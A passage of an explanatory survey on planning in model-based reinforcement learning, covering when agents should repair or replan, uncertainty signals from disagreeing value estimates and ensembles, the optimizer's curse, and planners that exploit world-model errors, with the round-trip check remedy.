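An agent can also learn how long to stick with its plans. *Enter the Void* (Sundar, Luo and Wang, 2025) adds a planner to Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from images and trains its behaviour inside it. The planner generates 256 rollouts of up to 15 steps and picks one that combines high predicted reward with high uncertainty, because the agent has most to learn from uncertain states. At every step, a small second network decides whether to continue with that rollout or make a new plan, without calculating a value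 gap. Its inputs include the current observation, how far through the plan the agent is, and the state in which the plan should end.

Sundar and colleagues found that planners like this tend to replan too often, so they made replanning less likely. The network outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and the agent replans with probability p². An output of 0.5 therefore leads to a new plan only 25% of the time. With this setup, the agent followed its plans for two to three steps on average, and occasionally for longer.

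That average partly reflects the squaring and the planner's preference for uncertain states, so it doesn't show that two or three steps is the best length. The full method finished randomly generated mazes 50% faster than ordinary Dreamer, but it also explored differently, so that comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sticking to plans.

### Repair, replan or abandon

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) presents a mathematical model with three responses for an agent whose plan has gone wrong. The agent can repair the plan while keeping its structure, make a completely new plan, or abandon the goal for a fallback such as asking a person for help.

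The best response depends on the depth of the damage, d. This is the share of the remaining actions that no longer work or that depend, directly or through other actions, on one that doesn't. The three responses are worth

$$\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{repair}}(d) &= V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma n\,\delta_R(d),\\
U_{\text{replan}} &= V - c_P - \sigma n\,\delta_P,\\
U_{\text{abandon}} &= W.
\end{aligned}$$

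Here V is the value of the best plan available after the damage, and Δ(d) is how far the repaired plan's value falls below V. $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the costs of computing a repair and a new plan. n is the number of actions left, and the two δ terms are the amounts of change per remaining action.

Each change of plan carries a penalty, σ, for the trouble it causes to others who were relying on the old plan, such as a person who approved it or another agent that planned around it. For example, if the delivery robot has reserved a lift and a second robot is waiting for its turn, a new route affects both robots.

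Tewari assumes that deeper damage makes a repair take more effort, produce a worse plan and cause more disruption, though never more disruption than a new plan would. Tewari also assumes that when the damage is total, repairing is no better than replanning, even leaving disruption aside. Under these assumptions, the advantage of repairing over replanning shrinks steadily as the damage gets deeper, so there is at most one depth at which the agent should switch from repairing to replanning.

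Tewari's example has 30 remaining actions, a best plan worth 40 and a fallback worth 30. Its formulas give these results:

| Price per change (σ) | Value of replanning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | Repair up to a depth of about 32%, then replan |
| 0.25 | 31 | Repair up to about 65%, then replan |
| 0.5 | 25 | Repair up to about 64%, then abandon |

At a price of 0.5, a new plan is worth less than the fallback, so the agent never replans. The percentages depend on cost curves that Tewari chose for illustration.

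The structure of the plan also matters. If the 30 actions form a single chain, each depending on the one before, a failure also damages every later action. With no penalty for changing the plan, the agent should then replan unless the failed action is among the last nine. If the actions form three separate chains of ten, it should replan only when the first action in a chain fails. This calculation overstates the damage when the agent can replace the failed action with another that has the same effect, because the later actions can then go ahead as planned.

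If computing a new plan takes almost no effort and changing plans carries no penalty, the threshold falls to nearly zero, and the agent should replan after every disturbance. Tewari concludes that as planning takes less computation, disruption to others becomes the only reason to keep a plan. But this assumes that a successful replan always finds the best plan available. A real planner can return a plan worse than the one it replaces, which is why fortified rollout keeps the old one. An agent with an unreliable planner therefore has a reason to keep its plan even if nobody else depends on it.

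If switching loses value, it can be right for an agent to keep a plan it wouldn't choose if it were starting from scratch. Suppose the rest of the robot's plan is worth 16 and a newly opened route is worth 17, but the robot would lose 2 by changing its lift reservation. A robot with no plan or reservation would choose the new route, but one already under way should keep its plan, because switching would leave it with only 15.

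Tewari proves a more general version of this for a plan that fits the world less well as disturbances add up. If revisions carried no penalty, the agent would never gain by keeping a plan that fits poorly. If every revision carries at least some fixed penalty, the agent should tolerate small mismatches, as long as the goal is worth pursuing. In 22 of 25 computed examples, the agent tolerated larger mismatches when disturbances were more frequent, probably because a repair would soon be out of date.

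The model also adds a recurring penalty that rises with each repair, on the assumption that repairs make a plan harder to work with. If this penalty eventually outweighs the extra effort of replanning, an agent that keeps revising its plan makes a limited number of repairs and then starts again. Repairing the plan forever can be optimal if the penalty levels off before that point. Neither result necessarily holds if some repairs simplify the plan.

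Tewari tested the mathematics numerically but ran no experiments with agents. The assumption that repairs change less than new plans do is supported by 2006 planning experiments by Fox and colleagues, which Tewari cites. In those experiments, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%. The model also fits a recent travel-planning benchmark in which no single strategy always won, though many other models would fit that result too.

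The same calculations show when an agent should measure the damage before acting. In the example with no penalty for changes, replanning is worth 37. Suppose the damage is equally likely to have a depth of 10%, where a repair is worth 39.4, or 60%, where a repair is worth 33.0. Repairing without measuring is worth 36.2 on average, so an agent that doesn't measure should replan and get 37. An agent that measures first can repair the shallow damage and replan after the deep damage, for an average of 38.2. Measuring therefore adds 1.2 on average, and is worthwhile if the penalty for measuring is smaller than that. If both possible depths were above the 32% threshold, the agent would replan either way, so measuring would add nothing.

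## Does disagreement between value estimates show what an agent does not know?

An agent deciding whether to keep, repair or drop its plan compares estimated values, so knowing when those estimates are poor would help. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to detect poor estimates without extra networks. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data would reduce it, unlike uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. An agent with a world model and a value function can estimate the value of its current state in many ways, one for each rollout length. If the estimates disagree, the model, the value function or both must be wrong.

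The k-step estimate for a state s has the same form as the total in a lookahead check, except that the rollout follows the agent's usual behaviour instead of a stored plan:

$$\hat v^{\,k}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{i}\,\hat r_i + \gamma^{k}\,\hat V(\hat s_k)\right].$$

With k = 0 there is no rollout, and the estimate is just the value function's answer for s. As k grows, more of the estimate comes from the model. Filos and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation across lengths from 0 to n, and call it model-value inconsistency:

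$$\sigma_n(s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\left(\hat v^{\,k}(s)-\bar v(s)\right)^2},$$

where $\bar v(s)$ is the average of the n + 1 estimates.

The value of a state is, by definition, the expected reward from the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it. Correct estimates must therefore agree no matter how many steps the agent simulates. The planning-time part of the gap uses the same fact but compares only two estimates.

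Suppose the delivery robot is four steps from its goal, and the true value of its current state is therefore 16. The robot knows the area around the goal but has rarely been in this corridor, where its value function is too low. The function returns 10 for the current state and 13 for the next one, then the correct values of 18 and 19 for the two states after that.

| Rollout length | Simulated reward | Value where the rollout ends | Estimate |
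|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | −3 | 19 | 16 |

The four estimates average 13.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. In a corridor the robot knew well, all four would be 16, so the standard deviation would be 0. The robot needs only one three-step rollout for the whole table, because the shorter rollouts are the first steps of that rollout.

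Disagreement should be greatest in unfamiliar states, because training makes the estimates agree only where there is data. Elsewhere the networks extrapolate, and the estimates can have different errors because they are computed differently. The zero-step estimate uses only the value network, while the five-step estimate runs the model five times first. Filos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which they fitted estimates of every length from 0 to 10 to the same ten data points. The estimates agreed near those points and spread apart elsewhere.

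### Exploring, avoiding and averaging

The simplest experiment by Filos and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid. An agent moved at random for 500 steps, and they deleted every move into or out of the top left corner from its data. The value estimates then disagreed more in that corner than in the cells the agent had visited. Every reward was zero, so the correct value was zero everywhere. The disagreement in the corner came from the random numbers the model and values had started with, which no data had corrected.

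An agent that always chose the action whose value estimates disagreed most reached the missing corner more often than one that moved at random, and did about as well as one guided by several separately trained value functions.

Filos and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, in which the agent chose the action whose value estimates disagreed least. At the same time, they raised the chance that a random move would replace the chosen one from 0.1 to 0.5. The agent was still less likely than a random mover to end up in the missing corner, so it was still cautious after the change. But it never had to detect the change. Its disagreement scores came from a model and values it had already learned, so they would have been the same without the change.

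Filos and colleagues trained a larger agent, called Muesli, on five games from Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels at random. They varied the number of training levels. Disagreement was low on the training levels and higher on levels the agent had never seen. As they added training levels, disagreement on the unseen levels fell and scores there rose.

This is what a measure of unfamiliarity should do. However, Filos and colleagues had added fixed random networks to Muesli's reward and value outputs to make its predictions vary more in unvisited states, and the disagreement might have been weaker without them. The result therefore only partly supports their claim that any agent with a model and a value function already has this signal.

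The next experiment tested exploration with a simulated two-legged walker, which normally earns up to 1 per step for walking upright. Filos and colleagues set every reward below a cut-off to zero, so the walker had to walk fairly well before it earned anything. They started from Dreamer and added planning, then averaging over rollout lengths, then a bonus for reaching states with high disagreement. The scores are out of 1,000, averaged over three runs:

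| Agent | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 570 | 80 |
| With planning | 240 | 40 |
| With planning and averaging | 690 | 210 |
| Same, plus a bonus for disagreement between lengths | 1,000 | 330 |
| Same, but the bonus comes from separate value functions | 980 | 280 |
| Same, but the bonus comes from separate models | 730 | 210 |

At the lower cut-off, the bonus for disagreement clearly helped, and it helped as much as the bonus from separate value functions. At the higher cut-off, every agent struggled, and the differences between the agents in the last four rows are too small to rank them after three runs.

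Averaging also helped in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The agent, VPN, normally averages its estimates over rollouts of up to five steps. In Breakout it scored 22.0 this way, compared with 13.8 using only the one-step estimate and 4.2 using only the five-step estimate. In Space Invaders the scores were 97.3, 53.9 and 28.6, in the same order. In Freeway, averaging and the one-step estimate did equally well. The five-step estimate was the worst of the three in every game, and worse than an agent with no model. VPN also learns from these estimates, so a bad one harmed its training as well as its choice of actions.

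None of these experiments used disagreement to trigger replanning. Averaging the estimates from different rollout lengths is the easiest part to use in a lookahead check, because the check's rollout already passes through every shorter length. Averaging might not always help, though. In the robot's corridor, the average is 13.5, while the two-step estimate is exactly right.

The check could also give a gap less weight when the value estimates behind it disagree. A gap of 3 should count for little if those estimates span a range of 6, and for much more if they nearly coincide. *ELVIS* (2026) similarly uses uncertainty in its value function to set how much distant simulated rewards count in a planner for camera-guided control.

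Replanning whenever disagreement is high seems less promising. The robot in the unfamiliar corridor is already on the best route, and a new search would use the same model and the same faulty value function. The robot would probably do better to drive on carefully and learn what the corridor is like.

### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement between the estimates doesn't prove that they are right. If the robot's value function is too high by 5 in every state short of the goal and there is no discounting, all four estimates in the table become 21 and their standard deviation is 0. With γ = 0.95, the estimates are too high by 4.3 to 5, and the standard deviation is still less than 0.3.

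The model and the value function can also make the same mistake. If the robot learned both while the now-locked door was still open, both give the route through it a value of 16. Dreamer is especially prone to this because it trains its value function only on the model's own rollouts. If the model wrongly predicts an open corridor, the value function learns to treat the corridor as a route to the goal, and further training brings the two estimates closer together without making them more accurate. Disagreement still helped Dreamer explore in the walker experiment, probably because its value function had not yet been trained enough to match the model in states the walker rarely reached.

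In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) trained an agent's model and value function together to agree, so that the value of each simulated state would match the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They also kept training on real experience, because agreement alone is easy to achieve. For example, a model that always predicts zero reward agrees perfectly with a value function that returns zero everywhere.

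Even with real experience, a version of the method that adjusted both sides of the equation at once did badly on Atari games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that it moved towards such trivial solutions. A version that held the later side fixed and adjusted only the earlier estimate towards it learned faster than the original agent in five of six environments.

Training for agreement can therefore improve an agent, but it also removes disagreements that could have been warnings, and it can spread errors. In small test problems, Farquhar and colleagues started the agent with an inaccurate reward model. This harmed joint training more than it harmed a method that adjusted only the value function, because the reward errors also distorted the model's predictions of where actions lead, which made the values even less accurate.

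Better agreement doesn't necessarily lead to better plans either. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) trained a model to make consistent predictions across horizons. Its long-range predictions became more accurate, and fewer of its simulated paths went through walls, but planning success rose by only 5% in relative terms. The planner mostly used predictions 50 to 100 steps ahead, while accuracy improved mainly beyond 200 steps.

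Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a case where measures based on reward and value missed errors that seemed to matter. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a successor to TD-MPC, on a simulated running task. Models that were worse at predicting how actions would change the runner's state tended to score lower. The rank correlation between prediction error and score was −0.90, where −1 means that one ordering is the exact reverse of the other. All five models predicted rewards well. The largest was nearly the best at predicting rewards, but it was the worst at predicting the effects of actions, and its score collapsed.

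Vakalis also ranked the models by Bellman residual, the difference between a state's value and the reward plus discounted value one step later. This measure is closely related to one-step disagreement. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.30 with the ranking by errors in predicted effects. Five related models on one task are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the concern that a model's values can agree with each other while its predictions about the world are wrong.

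### Ensembles of separately trained models

The more common way to measure what an agent doesn't know is to train several models or value functions separately and see how much their predictions differ. Each member of the ensemble starts from different random parameters and is often trained on different data, or on the same data in a different order. Because the members don't learn from each other, they are less likely to share mistakes than a value function and the model used to train it. The disadvantage is that each member needs its own parameters and training.

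In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that ensembles can also agree on wrong answers. They trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated movement tasks, with an ensemble of five one-step predictors for each. They ran 50-step rollouts and then repeated the same actions in the simulator. The predicted body positions moved steadily further from the true ones, but the ensemble's disagreement didn't rise with the error. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level of familiar states.

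Their explanation is that the rollouts drift towards situations that were common in training, whether or not the real actions lead there. The ensemble members agree about those situations because they were trained on many examples of them. The rollouts also overestimated rewards, perhaps because the agent was doing well in many of those situations. A lookahead check that used such a model could return a high value for a failing plan, and the ensemble members would still agree.

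Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble rises when the environment changes. They trained three predictors of the kind DINO-WM uses for the block-pushing task Push-T, then made the floor slippery partway through a run. The predictors' errors in the block's position nearly tripled, but their disagreement fell by 23%. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% when nothing had changed. The largest rise in disagreement, 13%, came from a change in lighting that had no effect on the block's movement.

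The cause seems to be that the predictors don't use the block's motion. They receive three camera frames, enough to show that the block is sliding. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest, which removed all signs of motion, and the errors on the slippery floor barely changed. The released DINO-WM model gave the same result, so it isn't limited to their own three predictors, which had only about 5% as much training. In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, so a model could predict well without using the block's motion.

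They suggested model-value inconsistency as an alternative signal but didn't test it. It could easily fail for the same reason. If neither the model nor the value function responds to the block's motion, a slippery floor can't make their estimates disagree.

The disagreement within an ensemble corresponds more closely to its errors near its training data. Vakalis found a rank correlation of 0.68 between the disagreement of five predictors and their errors when the actions were like those of a trained agent, but only 0.03 when they were random. Khan and Šiljak found a correlation of 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, which fell to 0.22 by step 15.

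Even when disagreement ranks errors correctly, it can badly understate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined an ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Over 100-step rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than the ensemble's standard deviation, when about 68% should have been. This was partly because every member continued from the ensemble's average prediction at each step, so their differences couldn't build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%.

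The ensemble's members also shared part of their network, which limited what they could disagree about. The estimates that Filos and colleagues compare share even more, since they all come from one model and one value function. In the robot's corridor, the value function is off by 6, but the standard deviation of the estimates is only 2.6. To set a threshold on disagreement, a designer therefore has to measure how large the real errors are at each level of disagreement.

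Uncertainty about what will happen is also different from danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot driving among obstacles and penalised plans on which an ensemble of models disagreed. Collisions rose from 26% to 34% of runs. The models' uncertainty had little to do with where the obstacles were, so the penalty pushed the robot onto routes that were more predictable but no safer. Penalising plans predicted to pass close to obstacles cut collisions to 1%.

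### Detecting unfamiliar states in other ways

An agent can also compare each prediction with what it then observes, which measures drift after a single step. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, this measure did react to the slippery floor, where the difference between predicted and observed features doubled. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) applies the idea to DreamerV3. The agent's model and behaviour are learned from the same training data, so if the model predicts an observation badly, the agent has probably not learned how to act in that situation either.

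Waiting for rewards to fall would be slower. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) points out that even frequent rewards may have to decline for some time before the agent can tell that anything has changed. The paper instead looks for changes in DreamerV2's internal predictions.

An agent can compare a prediction with an observation only after taking the step, so it can't use this method to reject a plan it has only simulated. It can, however, calculate disagreement for any simulated state. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) describes another way to check plans before the agent acts. It adds a separate network to DINO-WM that detects when a plan's predicted states are unlike the training data, and the planner avoids such plans. In simulated robot tasks, this planner needed less training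 data than earlier methods. A plan can still exploit the model's errors if its predicted states resemble the training data.

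## Can the check catch a plan that exploits errors in the model?

Planners often choose plans that exploit the model's errors because they search for the plan the model rates highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is correct on average.

Suppose the delivery robot considers 100 plans, each with a true value of 10. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. By the formula in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 100 such errors are about 5 standard deviations apart on average, so the highest is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The plan with the highest estimate therefore looks worth about 10 + 2.5 × 3 = 17.5, but the robot will get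 10.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any set of true values. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is really best, with true values v and estimates $\hat v$. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b .$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than w. The last difference is the error in the estimate of one fixed option. That error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

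The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. It averages 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two equally good options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. For 9,000, the number of rollouts in one DINO-WM search on Push-T, it would be about 3.8 if the errors were independent. The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, because a clearly better option would usually be chosen even without an error in its favor. But Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper shows that the overestimate shrinks more slowly than they first reported as the differences between true values grow. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22.

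A planner's candidates also share some of their errors, which reduces the effect. If the value function is too high by 5 everywhere, every plan's score rises by 5 and the ranking stays the same. CEM tends to increase the effect, though. Instead of choosing from a fixed list, it samples again near the plans that scored well, so it can move towards the model's errors.

### How much a second estimate reveals

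The robot could estimate the winning plan's value again before setting off. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the second estimate averages 10 and exposes the overestimate. If the robot repeats the same calculation with the same model, it gets 17.5 again and misses the overestimate.

Most second estimates fall somewhere in between. Let $e_i$ be the error in the first estimate of plan i, and $f_i$ the error in the second. Suppose both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their correlation is ρ. The second error can then be written as

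$$f_i = \rho\, e_i + u_i,$$

where $u_i$ averages zero and is independent of the first errors. The planner chose the winner w using only the first estimates, so its choice favours plans with a high $e_i$ but not those with a high $u_i$. For the winner, $u_w$ still averages zero. The plan's true value cancels when the agent subtracts one estimate from the other, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \mathbb{E}[e_w - f_w] = (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[e_w].$$

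The expected gap is one minus the correlation, times the overestimate. In the robot's case, where the overestimate averages 7.5, a threshold of 4 gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Average second estimate | Average gap | Chance that the gap exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 17.5 | 0 | 0% |

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Troy (2020), in *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, illustrates it with simulated patients whose quality of life doesn't change. Each patient is measured twice, and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8. Patients who averaged 16.6 on the first measurement averaged 17.5 on the second, closer to the overall average of about 20. In a trial without a control group, that increase could be mistaken for an effect of treatment.

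For a world model that draws its predictions at random, the correlation is the share of the error's variance that comes from mistakes the model repeats on every run. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging many new rollouts makes the second estimate steadier, but the estimate settles around 16, not 10.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested what happens as the errors become less correlated. Their agents played 57 Atari games using learned values for each action, without a world model. In the existing method, Double DQN, one network chooses an action during training and an older copy of that network values it. The copy shares many of the network's errors, and Double DQN overestimated values in 56 games. Training two sets of values on different batches of experience reduced the overestimate in 42 games. Giving each set its own network reduced it further, often so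 far that the values became too low. When each network also had its own store of experience, overestimation fell again, but the agent played substantially worse. A designer who trains a second model to check plans could face the same trade-off, because a more independent model may also be less accurate.

A large gap also doesn't mean that replanning will help. All 100 of the robot's plans are worth 10, so another search finds another plan worth 10 that looks worth 17.5. It makes more sense for the robot to keep the plan and replace the 17.5 with the second estimate, so that later checks use a realistic figure.

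Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimate by combining it with what the agent already believed about such plans, so no second estimate is needed. If plans on similar trips are worth 10 on average, and their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 3, about half of a score's excess over 10 is error. The robot should then expect 13.75 from a plan that scores 17.5. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this calculation would come from. An agent that records the predicted and actual results of its plans could estimate them, at least for tasks it repeats often.

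### When the search finds the model's mistakes

The robot's errors so far were random, but a learned model's errors follow patterns, and a search can find them. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, compare planning to an attack by the agent on its own model. In one example, they planned valve settings for a chemical reactor by repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction most improved the predicted result. The plan changed the valves abruptly, and the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction, with pressure above the permitted limit.

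"Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders" argues that a more efficient search is more likely to find plans that exploit the model's errors. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, gradient-based search, which adjusts the plan directly, failed completely, while the cross-entropy method (CEM) scored 10,955 on average. Adding a penalty for plans unlike the agent's past experience, using a network trained to remove noise from recorded sequences, raised the averages to 12,796 for gradient-based search and 12,967 for CEM. The penalty clearly helped gradient-based search, but scores varied by about 3,000, so the improvement for CEM is less certain.

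*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that such errors can matter even when they are rare in the training data, because the search concentrates on the sequences where they occur. A model's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that training usually rewards a model for predicting recorded futures, whereas a planner needs it to rank the results of many untried plans.

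How the planner chooses its final plan also matters. Yin and colleagues tested CEM, which returns the average of its best samples, and NG, which returns the single best-scoring sample. In one version of the Push-T experiment, both planners had to repeat each chosen action five times. CEM's final plans had a median predicted cost of 0.075, and the states they reached had a median cost of 0.081. NG's plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132, but the states they reached had a median cost of 0.535, about four times as high. More than a third of the movements in NG's plans were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM.

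Better searches can still help. With CEM, repeating actions let the planner explore larger movements without adding rollouts, and it avoided 74 of the 135 failures that Yin and colleagues recorded with the standard search across three world models. Problems arise when a search gets better at lowering the predicted cost but not at reaching the goal.

### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured when plans exploit errors in the model. Their title refers to images that fool a classifier. In their illustration, the classifier labels an optimised mosaic of coloured blocks a tabby with a probability of 0.99, though the mosaic looks nothing like a cat. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't.

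They ran CEM with its usual 300 samples and 30 iterations, but executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration, always from the same starting state. This gave them two costs for each plan. Both are distances to the goal picture in the model's features, one from the predicted final state and the other from the state the simulator reached.

The experiment on Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, used DINO-WM and 148 problems. Success peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 iterations, success was 0.28. The declines were smaller with LeWM, a model that learns its own image features. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from a peak of 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

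Tian and colleagues compared planners by taking the problems that at least one iteration's plan solved and calculating the share that the final plan failed. They call this share the adversarial rate. On Wall, the final plan failed 64 of 122 such problems, or 52%. The rate was 16% on Cube and 7% on TwoRoom. Wherever they could compare the failed final plan with a successful one, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost.

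The 52% overstates how many successes the agent could keep by stopping sooner. The best single iteration solved about 83 of the 148 problems, well short of 122, which means that many problems were solved at some iterations but not at others. Some of those successes may have been near misses that worked by luck, rather than good plans that further search spoiled. The fall from 83 successes to 58 is a better measure of the harm from searching too long.

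Limiting actions to the range seen in training raised success on Wall to 0.52 but lowered it to 0.61 on Cube and 0.70 on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of actions were outside that range before the limit. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted badly.

Tian and colleagues also tested whether any simple score could identify the failing plans. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They used plans from problems that an earlier iteration had already solved:

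| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A lookahead check that ran the whole plan through the same model before the agent moved would get the predicted cost. On Wall, this cost was no better than guessing at identifying which plans would fail. The novelty scores, including Jing and Boularias's, did little better. The planner had searched for predicted states that looked like success, and it had found them for the failing plans too.

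### Inferring the actions from the predicted states

Unlike a fake cat picture, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result. Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether those actions are consistent with that result. It uses a small separate network that infers the actions between a pair of states.

DINO-WM and LeWM predict one state for every five actions, and two such states can't determine all five. If the delivery robot ends up two squares east and three squares north, it may have gone east first or north first. Only the total movement is certain. On TwoRoom, a network trained to infer the total explained 96% of its variation in new data, whereas one trained to infer each action did no better than always guessing the average. The round-trip check therefore uses the total:

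1. Before any planning, the small network learns from the world model's own training data. It sees two consecutive encoded frames and learns to give the sum of the five actions between them.
2. During the search, the world model predicts the states that each candidate plan will lead to, as usual.
3. For each pair of consecutive predicted states, the small network infers the sum of actions that would lead from one to the other.
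4. The planner compares this with the sum that the plan actually contains, squares the difference, and averages over the H blocks of five actions. The result is the plan's mismatch, r.
5. The planner adds the mismatch to the predicted cost and keeps the candidates with the lowest total for the next iteration.

In symbols, a plan's total is

$$\text{total} = \hat c + \lambda r, \qquad r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\bigl\|\hat S_j - S_j\bigr\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\hat c)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)} .$$

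Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, $S_j$ is the sum of the plan's actions in block j, and $\hat S_j$ is the sum that the small network infers from the predicted states. The weight λ scales the mismatch to the predicted cost, using their standard deviations (sd) across the candidates. The designer picks β, which sets how much the mismatch counts.

The mismatch only has to change the ranking of the plans, not identify every bad one. Suppose the model gives a bad plan a cost of 0.1 and a good one a cost of 0.3. Adding their scaled mismatches of 0.5 and 0.2 brings the totals to 0.6 and 0.5, so the planner chooses the good plan.

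*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already added a penalty of this kind to planning and reported gains on six tasks with four world models. Its network infers the action itself instead of a sum. When Tian and colleagues tried inferring the action itself on Wall, success rose to 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the sum.

### Where the remedy helped

Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages all its samples, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs. Each row shows how many problems the planner solved at some iteration, how many of those its final plan failed, and the final plan's success rate with and without the round-trip check:

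| World model and task | Planner | Solved | Then failed | Adversarial rate | Success alone | With round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
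| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

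The MPPI success rates are for a plan sampled at the end of the search, while its adversarial rates are for the average plan.

The round-trip check raised success in all seven settings with an adversarial rate above 10%, five of them significantly. It produced no significant gain in the other six, and success fell in five of those. If the planner is already finding good plans, the penalty can steer it away from them. The gain on Reacher, a jointed arm, was small despite the high adversarial rate. The arm's motion depends on its torques in a more complicated way, so their sum is less useful for predicting where the arm will end up.

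A designer therefore needs to know the adversarial rate before using the remedy. Tian and colleagues say that about 50 practice problems are enough to measure it. But the test has to execute a plan after every iteration, starting from the same point each time. This is easy in a simulator but often impractical on a physical robot.

The added computation takes only 0.2% of planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. A bigger search didn't achieve the same result. CEM scored only 0.45 on Wall with three times as many samples, and 0.56 when stopped at its best iteration.

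The round-trip check can also weaken under a long search. With 60 iterations instead of 30, success on Wall with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Boney and colleagues had warned that a planner may exploit weaknesses in the network meant to restrain it, although they expected their noise-removing network to avoid this. In the round-trip check, the predicted states might contain traces of the planned actions, because the world model receives those actions as input. The small network could then recover the right sum even if the predicted movement was wrong.

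### The error in the Wall data

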